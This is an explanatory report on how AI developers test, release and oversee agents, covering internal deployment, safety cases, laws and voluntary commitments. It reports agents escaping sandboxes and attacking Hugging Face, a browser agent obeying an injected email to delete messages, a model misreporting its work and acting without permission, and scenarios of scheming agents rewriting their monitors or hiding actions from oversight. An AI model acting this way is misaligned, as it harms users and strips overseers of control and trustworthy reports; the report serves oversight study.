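Suppose the user asks the ticket-buying agent for a train on Friday and it finds one on Saturday. A confirmation step gives the user a last chance to notice the mistake before the scaffold submits the card details. This works only if the agent asks and the user reads the question. If, for illustration, an agent had a 95% chance of asking before each important action, it would have about a 36% chance of asking every time over 20 such actions (0.95^20). Steinberger's users also tended to turn off prompts that came too often. OpenAI's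 refusal to let the agent make bank transfers is safer in this respect because it does not depend on the user's attention.

Prompt injection was another danger. OpenAI launched the agent without ChatGPT's memory feature, which left less private information for an attacker to extract. Only paying customers could use the agent, with a monthly limit of 400 messages on the most expensive plan and 40 on most others. These limits probably had as much to do with computing costs as with safety, but they still limited how quickly a hidden fault could cause harm.

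The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the company could monitor it, change its safeguards for everybody at once or withdraw it.

#### What outsiders could verify

Both OpenAI and SecureBio tested the agent's biology skills, but other claims were harder to verify. The same GreaterWrong forum review, *ChatGPT Agent*, argues that OpenAI should have stated whether it had put in place the security controls its framework requires at the High level. It adds that the standard is so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it. The review also criticises OpenAI for not discussing misalignment, the risk that the agent pursues aims its developer did not intend.

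The break-in at Hugging Face makes that omission look more serious. OpenAI's assessment of ChatGPT agent focused on people who might misuse it, but the prototype that attacked Hugging Face broke its limits on its own, without a malicious user.

### A research preview of a browser agent

Laboratories often call an early agent a research preview, meaning an experimental product open to a limited group of users under stated conditions. Anthropic used the label in August 2025 for Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms in the user's browser. Anthropic first gave access to 1,000 people from a waiting list, all subscribers to its most expensive individual plan.

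The main danger was prompt injection. Anthropic gave the example of an email containing instructions to delete messages for security reasons. When a user asked an early version of the agent to deal with their inbox, it treated the email as an instruction and deleted their messages without asking.

Anthropic measured this risk before the preview opened. Its testers tried 123 attacks from 29 scenarios, and 23.6% of them succeeded when the agent had no special protection. The company then added several safeguards:

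- users chose which websites the agent could use;
- the agent asked before publishing, buying or sharing personal data;
- Anthropic blocked some kinds of site, including financial services;
- classifiers looked for suspicious instructions and unusual requests for data.

With the safeguards on, 11.2% of the attacks succeeded, less than half the earlier rate but still high for software with access to somebody's email. If the agent faced ten such attacks, each with an independent 11.2% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 70% of the time (1 − 0.888^10). Anthropic said it wanted the rate much closer to zero before offering the agent more widely, but it did not commit to a figure.

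In November 2025 Anthropic reported an attack success rate of about 1% for the agent with Claude Opus 4.5 and newer safeguards, and opened the preview to all subscribers on its most expensive individual plans. At that rate, at least one of ten attacks would succeed about 10% of the time, and Anthropic still described 1% as a meaningful risk. The newer test used an attacker that adapted its methods and could try repeatedly, which probably made it harder than the August test, so the two rates are not directly comparable, but the improvement was almost certainly real.

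The preview let Anthropic observe attacks and mistakes that its testers had not imagined, with 1,000 volunteers instead of millions of customers. Single tests are a poor substitute for this experience. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argued that testing one request at a time may miss how models behave as a conversation develops.

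The 1,000 users had agreed to the risk, but the people they emailed had not, so those people depended on Anthropic's rules about confirmations and blocked sites.

### How many developers publish their tests

ChatGPT agent is unusually well documented. For their 2025 index, Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 kinds of information about each of 30 prominent agents, including chat products, browser agents and tools for businesses. They used public sources and invited the developers to correct the entries.

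Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The researchers found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about tests by outsiders for 23.

Some developers may test their agents without publishing the results, so these figures measure what developers disclose rather than how safe the agents are. Many of the agents also run on models whose laboratories have published system cards. A customer can learn from such a card how readily the model helps with weapons, but not whether an agent that another company built on it asks permission before spending money. The sample consists of prominent products, so it also gives little idea of what hobbyists disclose, though they probably publish even fewer tests.

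Anthropic's risk reports assess the company's overall risk instead of one model's test results, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. System cards usually lack such an assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out its case on misaligned models as a series of numbered claims, with a section on the limits of the argument. Readers can see which claim they reject and what would follow if it were false. The report also includes Claude's review of this assessment, which is useful for looking for gaps but hardly independent.

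### An individual developer and a laboratory compared

The table compares typical practice. Some individuals do much better than the middle column suggests, and some laboratories do worse than the right column suggests.

| | Individual developer | Laboratory with a release framework |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | The developer starts to worry, as Leahy and Ozyrus did | A new model, or a change that the laboratory considers significant |
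| **Testing** | Informal, often by the first users | Planned tests of named capabilities, some by outside organisations |
| **Access** | Usually private, or public code that anyone can copy | Accounts, usage limits and vetted groups |
| **Monitoring** | Little or none once other people run the code | Automated monitors on the laboratory's own servers |
| **Reversal** | The developer can stop updates but cannot recall copies | The laboratory can withdraw access but cannot undo what the agent has done |
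| **Disclosure** | A blog post, a warning label or public code | System cards and risk reports, with some information removed |
| **Accountability** | Reputation, and criticism from other developers | Named decision-makers, board oversight, some outside review and a few legal duties |

Formal practice is stronger than self-imposed limits on access, monitoring and reversal, largely because the company runs the agent on its own servers rather than because of the framework. An individual who offered an agent through a small online service could also limit the number of accounts, block bank transfers and turn the service off. Monitoring is harder to copy because it is expensive. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs.

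Laboratories also test much better than individuals do, mainly because they decide in advance what to look for. A hobbyist cannot hire biosecurity experts, but could still write down three things the agent must never do, ask a friend to try to make it do them, and wait to publish it until the friend fails.

A framework can also delay a release that a company wants to make. OpenAI says it has held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It is hard to know how much the written rules contributed, since the company made the decision only months after the Hugging Face attack and under considerable public pressure. But employees who want a delay can cite the rules, and Anthropic's policy protects staff who report that the company has broken it.

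Laboratories rely on their own judgement where a strict rule would hold them back most. They decide whether a new tool is significant, whether a doubtful test result counts as crossing a threshold, and when a safeguard is good enough. The people who make these decisions may also gain from the release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, is one of the company's founders. He may be very careful, and a founder has more power to stop a release than a junior safety researcher, but a decision to release would be easier to trust if someone with nothing to gain also had to agree.

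## Rules for AI systems used only inside a company

Release frameworks mostly apply when a laboratory offers a model to outsiders. The prototype that broke into Hugging Face was never offered to outsiders. In January 2025, a year and a half before the break-in, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that tests just before release come too late for some of the most serious risks.

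### Harm before release

METR starts with ordinary products. Manufacturers crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards before they sell them, because the main danger is to the customer. This works for AI too, as long as most of the risk comes from malicious customers or very wide use. But a powerful model can harm people who never use it, even while the developer keeps it private:

- **Theft.** Somebody steals the weights, or the methods needed to train a similar model.
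- **Misuse by insiders.** An employee uses the model for practical or ideological ends of their own.
- **The system's own actions.** An agent sabotages research or copies its weights to an outside computer. This could happen as early as training.

A company can usually stop an employee from misusing a model by switching it off, but a thief can still take the stored weights. For this reason, METR considers training a model harder to reverse than using it internally or releasing it through the company's own servers.

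METR wants companies to forecast what their next model will be able to do, and not to train one that their safeguards cannot handle. At a minimum, they should test a model for dangerous capabilities before most of their staff start using it. They should also secure the weights, monitor internal use, protect whistleblowers and publish how they make these decisions. Researchers who handle dangerous pathogens need strong security long before there is a product to sell. METR still wants tests before release. It concedes that secrecy gives some protection, since thieves are less likely to look for a model they have never heard of.

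The warning about the system's own actions has the most support from events in 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked another company during an internal test. The evidence for misuse by employees is weaker, though a company that caught an employee misusing a system would have little reason to announce it.

Earlier tests would not have been enough on their own. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview for a day before its staff used it widely, but missed the behaviour that later caused a few dozen incidents. METR's demand for monitoring during internal use therefore matters at least as much as its demand for earlier tests.

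### Why a company might keep its best model

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues, most of them at Apollo Research, examined why companies might use their most advanced systems only internally. A system that can do the work of AI researchers could be worth more to its developer than the fees customers would pay. Selling it would also let competitors study it. A company that expects the first developer of AGI to win the whole market therefore has two reasons not to sell its best model.

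Stix and colleagues acknowledge that there was little public evidence that companies hold back AI systems for competitive reasons. OpenAI had kept Voice Engine, a speech generator, internal for more than a year. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release. These delays show that companies can wait to release a system, but not that competition was the reason. OpenAI spent some of the Voice Engine delay on safety research.

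So far, the large AI labs have kept selling their best models. In late September 2026, Mowshowitz complained in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post on thezvi, that OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing new models too quickly. The incentive to keep models inside the company could still grow as they become better at research.

Stix and colleagues also expect internal versions to have weaker safeguards, because safeguards often make a model less capable and faults that affect only staff do less damage to the company's reputation. Companies already experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. An internal agent may also need wider permissions than any customer would give it, for example when a company uses it to speed up research.

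1. It lets the agent read the company's code, so that the agent can check it for errors. The code may include the programs that monitor the agent.
2. It lets the agent write code for training the next model. A person reviews each change.
3. The agent writes more code than people can review, so the company lets it add changes by itself.

Each step saves time, and by the third the agent can change the systems that are supposed to control it and its successors.

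### Apollo's two scenarios

In the first of the two scenarios that Stix and colleagues consider, the company loses control. The agent in the example above is "scheming", meaning it secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. It uses its research work to gain computing power and access, and might pass its goals on to the next model. Because the company uses the agent for research, perhaps even safety research, the people who might notice the scheming rely on the agent's own work.

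In the second scenario, a company automates its research so successfully that its systems improve very quickly, and a few people gain enormous power before governments or the public realise it. This could happen even if the AI does what it is told. Stix and colleagues fear that it could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or all at once.

Both scenarios depend on AI research speeding up greatly without outsiders noticing. The incidents of 2026 were much smaller. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and nobody has shown that they had a long-term plan. But the incidents confirmed one assumption behind the scenarios, that a company can go days without noticing what its own agents are doing.

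### What other industries do before a sale

Stix and colleagues compared AI with seven other areas: biological agents and toxins, new chemicals, new pesticides, research on nuclear reactors, experimental aircraft, drugs, and medical devices. They concentrated on the first three because harm from these substances can spread quickly and widely and be hard to reverse, which they think could also be true of AI. Developers in these industries face rules while a substance is still in the laboratory. The rules commonly require risk assessments, limit who may handle the substance, and make developers share safety-critical information.

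The comparison is persuasive about when precautions should start, because a pathogen can be dangerous even if it is not for sale. It is less helpful for deciding what to test, because a laboratory normally knows which pathogens it holds, while an AI company may discover what its model can do only after staff start using it.

Stix and colleagues make five proposals, meant to work together so that one measure can catch what another misses:

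- **Tests for scheming.** Companies extend their frameworks to internal use, and test for scheming before it begins.
- **Rules on access.** They decide who may use a system and for what, with more access for people who need it.
- **Oversight.** A technical team monitors internal use, and a separate board supervises the decisions.
- **Limited disclosure.** Before internal use, the company writes a system card for cleared staff and government agencies.
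- **Emergency plans.** The company and the government agree in advance what to do if the other measures fail.

Limited disclosure addresses the usual objection that publishing details would help competitors or thieves, but it requires the public to trust a small group of officials to act on what they learn.

### METR's study of four companies

A year later, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and to private information about how their staff used and monitored them, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR examined whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could have started a small one, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. It expected this limit to weaken substantially within months.

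METR studied whole companies at a fixed time instead of waiting for each new product, so it could consider models that nobody planned to release. METR's own *Progress Report* (2026) calls the study the most rigorous independent assessment so far of catastrophic risks from AI development.

The companies could not veto the public report, but they could remove private information about themselves or drop out without anyone being told. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor important to its conclusions, partly because it needs good relations with the companies. A commenter under the report wrote, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." This makes the worrying part of the finding more credible than the reassuring part, since METR had little reason to exaggerate the danger to companies whose cooperation it wanted.

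### Internal use in the laboratories' frameworks

Before summer 2026, the large laboratories' frameworks already applied to some internal work. In its comparison of safety policies, METR found that companies typically planned to test models during training as well as before and after deployment. The companies were less specific about what had to be in place before their own staff could use a model.

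OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards during development only for models rated Critical. OpenAI studied several of the abilities that matter most inside a company as "research categories", but set no thresholds for them. These include a model's ability to work alone for long periods, copy itself and undermine safeguards.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, went a little further. It covers released models and, "in some cases", internal ones that might get around human oversight. If the remaining risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve a model for continued development and internal use. According to the framework, models run in sandboxes with limited outgoing connections by default. Two months after it was published, OpenAI's agents got out of their sandboxes, which had not been tested well enough against them.

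In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for AI research. This covers the danger that most worried Stix and colleagues. But a model that was good only at hacking could still be given to staff without such a review.

Anthropic's clearest precaution was to test Mythos Preview for a day before staff could use it widely. The tests were voluntary, and Anthropic could drop them for a later model.

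### New rules after the break-in

Right after discovering the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools on its research computers. It checked each project before allowing it to resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) adds that the company paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

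OpenAI also changed what it monitors. It had focused its monitoring on internal use and its most advanced training runs, which it considered riskiest, and so left some tests unmonitored. The new system examines the model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators, which read the whole sequence of events. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that much of the work on Astra, OpenAI's next model, stayed paused until OpenAI moved that work to more secure systems.

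Anthropic, by contrast, said its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In November it delayed training new models by six weeks, but said no safety incident had prompted the decision.

#### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, like those Google DeepMind's framework requires before broad release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) ties each case to a particular deployment, which can include use on real tasks inside a company. Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would make the safety argument earlier, before the finished model exists.

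Suppose that a team wants to train agents on programming tasks, and its safety case claims that they cannot reach the internet.

1. The team supports the claim with a description of the network and the results of tests in which earlier versions of the model tried to get out.
2. A colleague writes a "dissent report" that looks for holes in the argument. It might point out that the agents share a package server which nobody attacked in the tests.
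3. The team has to respond, perhaps by testing the server.
4. Senior leaders review the case, and any one of them can stop the run.
5. If somebody later finds a way out through the server, the claim no longer holds, and OpenAI pauses every run that relied on it.

The fifth step would have mattered in June 2026, when OpenAI's responders let a run continue after finding that its agents were using an internal service to move through the network.

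In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the Chinese journalist 卜 reports that the reviewers include a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The leader responsible for a run also answers for its safety case in performance reviews. If nobody responds to an urgent alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

Giving each reviewer a veto reverses the unilateralist's curse, because the most cautious reviewer decides instead of the most optimistic. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 60% chance of wrongly approving a flawed case, and they judge independently. Under a majority vote, the case passes if all three approve it (0.6³) or exactly two do (3 × 0.6² × 0.4), which gives about 65%. With vetoes, all three have to approve it, so the chance falls to about 22%. But vetoes also block more sound cases, about 27% of them if each reviewer wrongly rejects 10%.

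In practice, the three executives would not judge independently, because they all work for OpenAI and would all feel pressure to avoid an expensive delay. An outside reviewer with a veto would do more for the public than a fourth executive.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as a long-standing practice in safety-critical industries. OpenAI admits that it cannot yet make a safety case for AI as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because new abilities appear as models improve. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star".

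The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out another limit of the guidelines, which cover reinforcement learning but not internal use or release. The attack on Hugging Face happened during an evaluation, so a safety case for training might not have applied to it. Mowshowitz was unsure the proposal would be enough, but thought it would be far better than current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

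#### From training to internal use

OpenAI's new safety review, required before internal use, fills part of this gap. The company now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models only if they have no live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the research systems or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

Internal use is riskier in one respect, because employees may connect a model to the internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal systems. In those cases, OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring, and it now monitors all internal use with tools.

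OpenAI has also built a faster off switch, the "Control Room", which it says can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. The switch is part of the system that runs the models, so individual teams don't have to build their own. After an agent in training reached the internet on 20 September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. California alleges that the agent kept running for two hours after OpenAI detected the escape. A 35-second switch helps in such a case only if somebody gives the order promptly, so the automatic pause in the September proposal is the more important change.

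News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI then proposed, on 30 November, that all developers should have to show adequate safeguards before building models beyond agreed levels of capability. The first level would depend on whether people can still monitor a model reliably.

OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, the measure Leahy used for his copy of GPT-2. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that scores from different laboratories are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Better scaffolds could also make an agent more dangerous without changing its perplexity. OpenAI did not specify who would enforce the limits.

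### What the law requires

The measures described so far are largely voluntary. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 existing and proposed laws in the United States and the European Union, and found that most could be read to cover more than public or commercial release, and that some explicitly included internal use. But the main laws on advanced AI apply only to models trained with a great deal of computing power, which excludes nearly every individual developer.

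#### The European Union

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act contains two exemptions for research. One covers systems and models that a developer makes and uses solely for scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. A programmer who tests the ticket agent on an imitation website is therefore exempt, but may not be if the agent buys real tickets. Even then, the Act places few duties on an agent of this kind, since its strictest rules concern uses such as hiring or credit.

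The Act's rules on general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, matter most for a laboratory. They mainly affect models that a company places on the EU market. A recital, which explains the Act but is not binding by itself, says that a company's own model falls outside these rules if the company uses it purely for internal processes, it is not essential to a product or service for others, and it does not affect people's rights. If a company uses a secret model to build its commercial models, lawyers could argue about whether the secret model is "essential" to them.

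The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A common estimate of a model's training operations is 6 × its parameters × its training tokens. A model the size of the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, would have to train on about 10^15 (a million billion) tokens to reach the threshold, so hobbyists will not cross it by accident.

A developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can happen before release. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also promise to assess severe risks throughout a model's life, with lighter tests at chosen points, and to protect the weights of unreleased models. The full report on a model is due only when it goes on the market. OpenAI gives two examples of when it might run the lighter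 tests: when it releases an updated model and when it suspects a change in risk. It does not list the start of internal use, although that would be an obvious addition.

#### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and puts most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must review their safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set.

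The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The known harm at Hugging Face was far below that, so a company could comply with these rules and still suffer similar break-ins. But an article on TensorFeed notes that the framework OpenAI wrote for SB 53 has an advantage over the Preparedness Framework, because it is the part of OpenAI's policy "that the law can actually hold it to".

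New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law and also applies to large developers, so an individual who builds an agent on a rented model has no duties under it.

Illinois's SB 315 concerns audits, which address a weakness of the other state laws, since a company that writes its own framework and assesses itself may overlook its own mistakes. For unreleased models, the value of an audit depends on whether the auditor is allowed to examine internal use or only finished products.

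| Law | An individual's prototype built on a rented model | A laboratory's unreleased model | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Usually outside the main duties | Partly covered, mainly if the company intends to sell it | August 2025 for general-purpose models |
| California's SB 53 | Not covered | Covered for catastrophic risks from internal use | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not covered | Covered on broadly the same lines as in California | 1 January 2027 |

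Ordinary law still applies to what an agent does. Someone whose prototype breaks into a company's systems may face a lawsuit even if no AI law mentions prototypes. California's case against OpenAI, for example, relies partly on public nuisance. But lawsuits usually come after the damage, and an anonymous operator, like the one behind MJ Rathbun, may be hard to sue.

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do. Such a law could apply as soon as a model reached a certain level of capability, whether or not it was for sale.

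### Could stricter release rules make things worse?

Most safety rules make a company do something before it releases a model. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from summer 2026, argues that this may be a mistake unless the company also slows down development and internal use. If the company delays only the release, it keeps improving its private models while the public falls further behind.

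The post's main argument concerns AI systems that could eventually take power from people. If a company uses a model with harmful goals to build its successor, the successor may inherit those goals and become powerful enough to escape control after release. Checking the successor just before release would probably be too late, because a very capable model might hide its goals or persuade people to release it. The better time to intervene is before the first model starts doing the company's research.

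Delaying a model's release also has disadvantages for outsiders. They have less time to understand what AI can do, independent researchers cannot study the best models, and a few companies hold more power. AI Futures Notes argues that giving selected partners access provides only a small part of the benefits of release. It tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training it.

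The post considers several objections to public release. A public model could help people make weapons or attack computers, and a short delay probably reduces that risk. Competitors could use the model to speed up their own AI research, which the author considers perhaps the biggest drawback. Delaying release could also be a political step towards slowing development. The author still leans towards release, but says they could easily change their mind.

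Companies themselves create most of the gap between internal use and public release. In the case of Mythos Preview, 105 days passed between wide use by Anthropic's staff and the public release of Fable 5. The US government's export controls later kept Fable 5 off the market for another 19 days, but no release law caused the first, longer delay. GPT-4 had also spent six months inside OpenAI before any release laws existed.

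Legal duties might add to the delay before a release, but probably not by much if they mostly require reports. Before releasing a model, a large developer covered by SB 53 has to publish its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company that has already done the tests can write this up fairly quickly. The concern about delay would apply more to a rule that required months of new tests.

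Defenders such as Mozilla also made good use of the delay, which counts against the claim that giving a few partners access brings little benefit, at least in computer security. It is weaker evidence that such access helps the general public understand AI, because few people learn much about AI from a Firefox patch.

The argument is more convincing about rules that apply only at release. A company can avoid such rules by keeping its best model private while still using it for research. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was too willing to deceive users and exceed its instructions, is a small example. The decision protected customers but left OpenAI free to keep working with the underlying model. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI hopes to train future models from that same base.

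That is a reason to apply safety rules earlier, as METR proposed, but a poor reason to drop them at release. Companies could also narrow the gap in knowledge without giving everyone access. OpenAI took at least 10 weeks to tell the public that its long-running model had escaped a sandbox, and it could have disclosed this much sooner without releasing the model.

For models that can nearly automate AI research, AI Futures Notes goes further and proposes that companies release them before using them for that research. This would give outsiders a chance to find faults before the model helped to build its successor. But the public would then be the first to use a powerful model for real work, and the company could not undo the damage if the model turned out to be dangerous. The concern behind the proposal is that a model's first real work should not be the work with the highest stakes. A company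 could address much of that concern by starting with a few employees and ordinary tasks, and by publishing its test results before letting the model work on its successor.

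## Whether developers keep their voluntary commitments

Most of the new rules for AI used inside a company, such as OpenAI's safety cases for training, are still promises the company made to itself. AI companies have been making voluntary promises to governments and the public since 2023, long enough to see how well they have kept them.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined a year later. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect unreleased weights, and help people recognise AI-generated images and sound.

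In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored every case, agreed on about 76% of them, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

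The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with four. Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated images and sound, with an average of 92%, but half of them made no models that produce either and so had nothing to label. The other half averaged 84%.

The companies scored worst on securing model weights, which matters a great deal for an unreleased model. Eleven companies got no points. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, and the individual scores they describe fit the lower figure. Only Anthropic had published evidence of a programme for detecting insiders who might steal weights. The companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%.

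A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise, because the companies promised to protect their model weights, not to publish how they do it. Some details would also help thieves. But for each security indicator, at least one company had public evidence, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

A high score is also weak evidence, because many of the commitments were vague. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study does not establish whether the companies would have done the same things without the commitments.

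### The AI Safety Index

The summer edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a more recent comparison from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and an optional company survey. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for existential safety |
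|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The last column covers preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival. OpenAI did best in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a range of outside testers. The index came out in early July 2026, about two weeks before OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

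Both the index and the White House study mainly measure what companies disclose. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. A company may do good safety work that it never publishes, or publish a good policy that fails in practice. For example, the sandboxes described in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework did not contain its agents in July. The reviewers were not grading those sandboxes and could not have known about the break-in.

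Changes to published promises are easier to check. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain dangers. The four had also gradually reversed earlier bans on military use. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

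### Anthropic's revised promises

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each higher level. It defined the first few levels and committed the company to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". This would have made Anthropic write each set of rules before it needed them, when it had less to gain from lenient ones.

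In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because testers had found that the model might help novices build biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the latest policy, dated 14 May, did not publicly define ASL-4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version of the policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It later said the policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered detailed tests to warn that a model was approaching the next level, and that these were still missing.

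Anthropic had therefore kept part of the promise and dropped the rest. Its main list of policy changes did not mention this, though a marked-up copy linked from the same page did.

The version of 14 May also narrowed the security standard that Claude Opus 4 had to meet. Anthropic no longer required its defences to stop theft by employees with access to the systems that handle the weights. Such employees are very hard to stop, and a company should not claim protection it cannot provide. But Anthropic lowered the standard just before having to meet it, when outsiders have most reason to suspect that the deadline drove the decision.

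The February 2026 revision went further. Anthropic had originally promised to hold back a model it found too risky until it had adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The current policy also allows Anthropic to argue that competitors would impose similar risks anyway, so a company that paused alone would lose its position without making the world much safer.

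The index's reviewers called such changes "moving goalposts" and said they had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Karnofsky (2024) had already defended frequent revision in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He argues that research on AI risk could take decades to mature, so companies should publish rough commitments early and improve them, as they do with their products. In his view, critics should worry less about a lack of rigour and more about how often companies revise their commitments and whether they resolve the open questions.

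This defence works well for changes that reflect what the company has learned about a danger or a safeguard, but less well for the February change, because a competitor's progress does not make a model safer. Anthropic's revised promise may still be more honest than one it did not expect to keep. But people who relied on the old promise lost the protection it was supposed to give them under intense competition.

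### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex that October. The new model was better than GPT-6 Astra at writing and at completing demanding tasks without help. It was also less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up too easily.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model had become less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission. It sometimes tried to use outside tools even when this might be unsafe. Jain said developers have to balance keeping a model within its limits against the risk of making it too quick to give up. The agents' attack on Hugging Face had shown what can happen when a model is very persistent.

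The decision had a commercial cost. OpenAI competes with Anthropic for developers, and it announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, where it had often presented new products. But the cost was limited, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and could keep selling it. The episode is good evidence that a laboratory will sometimes enforce its own standard, but it is little evidence of what OpenAI would do if a competitor had a much better model.

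OpenAI also kept the underlying model, which it hopes to build on. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the company is investigating what caused the problems. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports that OpenAI gave no new release date when it confirmed the decision.

#### The end of the training pause

OpenAI treated the shelved release as separate from its 11-day pause in training. The pause ended on 1 October, though OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October. During the pause, teams of agents tested OpenAI's research systems for ways out. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the agents found ways to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses before it resumed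 training. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

The tests also helped people outside OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the tests revealed a flaw in Brotli, a common data-compression tool, that could let attackers run code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in February without knowing it was a security risk, but they released a new version only after OpenAI told them.

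On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems during a review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. Outsiders know when training resumed, but they have to rely on OpenAI's claim that it was safe to resume.

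### Why neither company wants to wait alone

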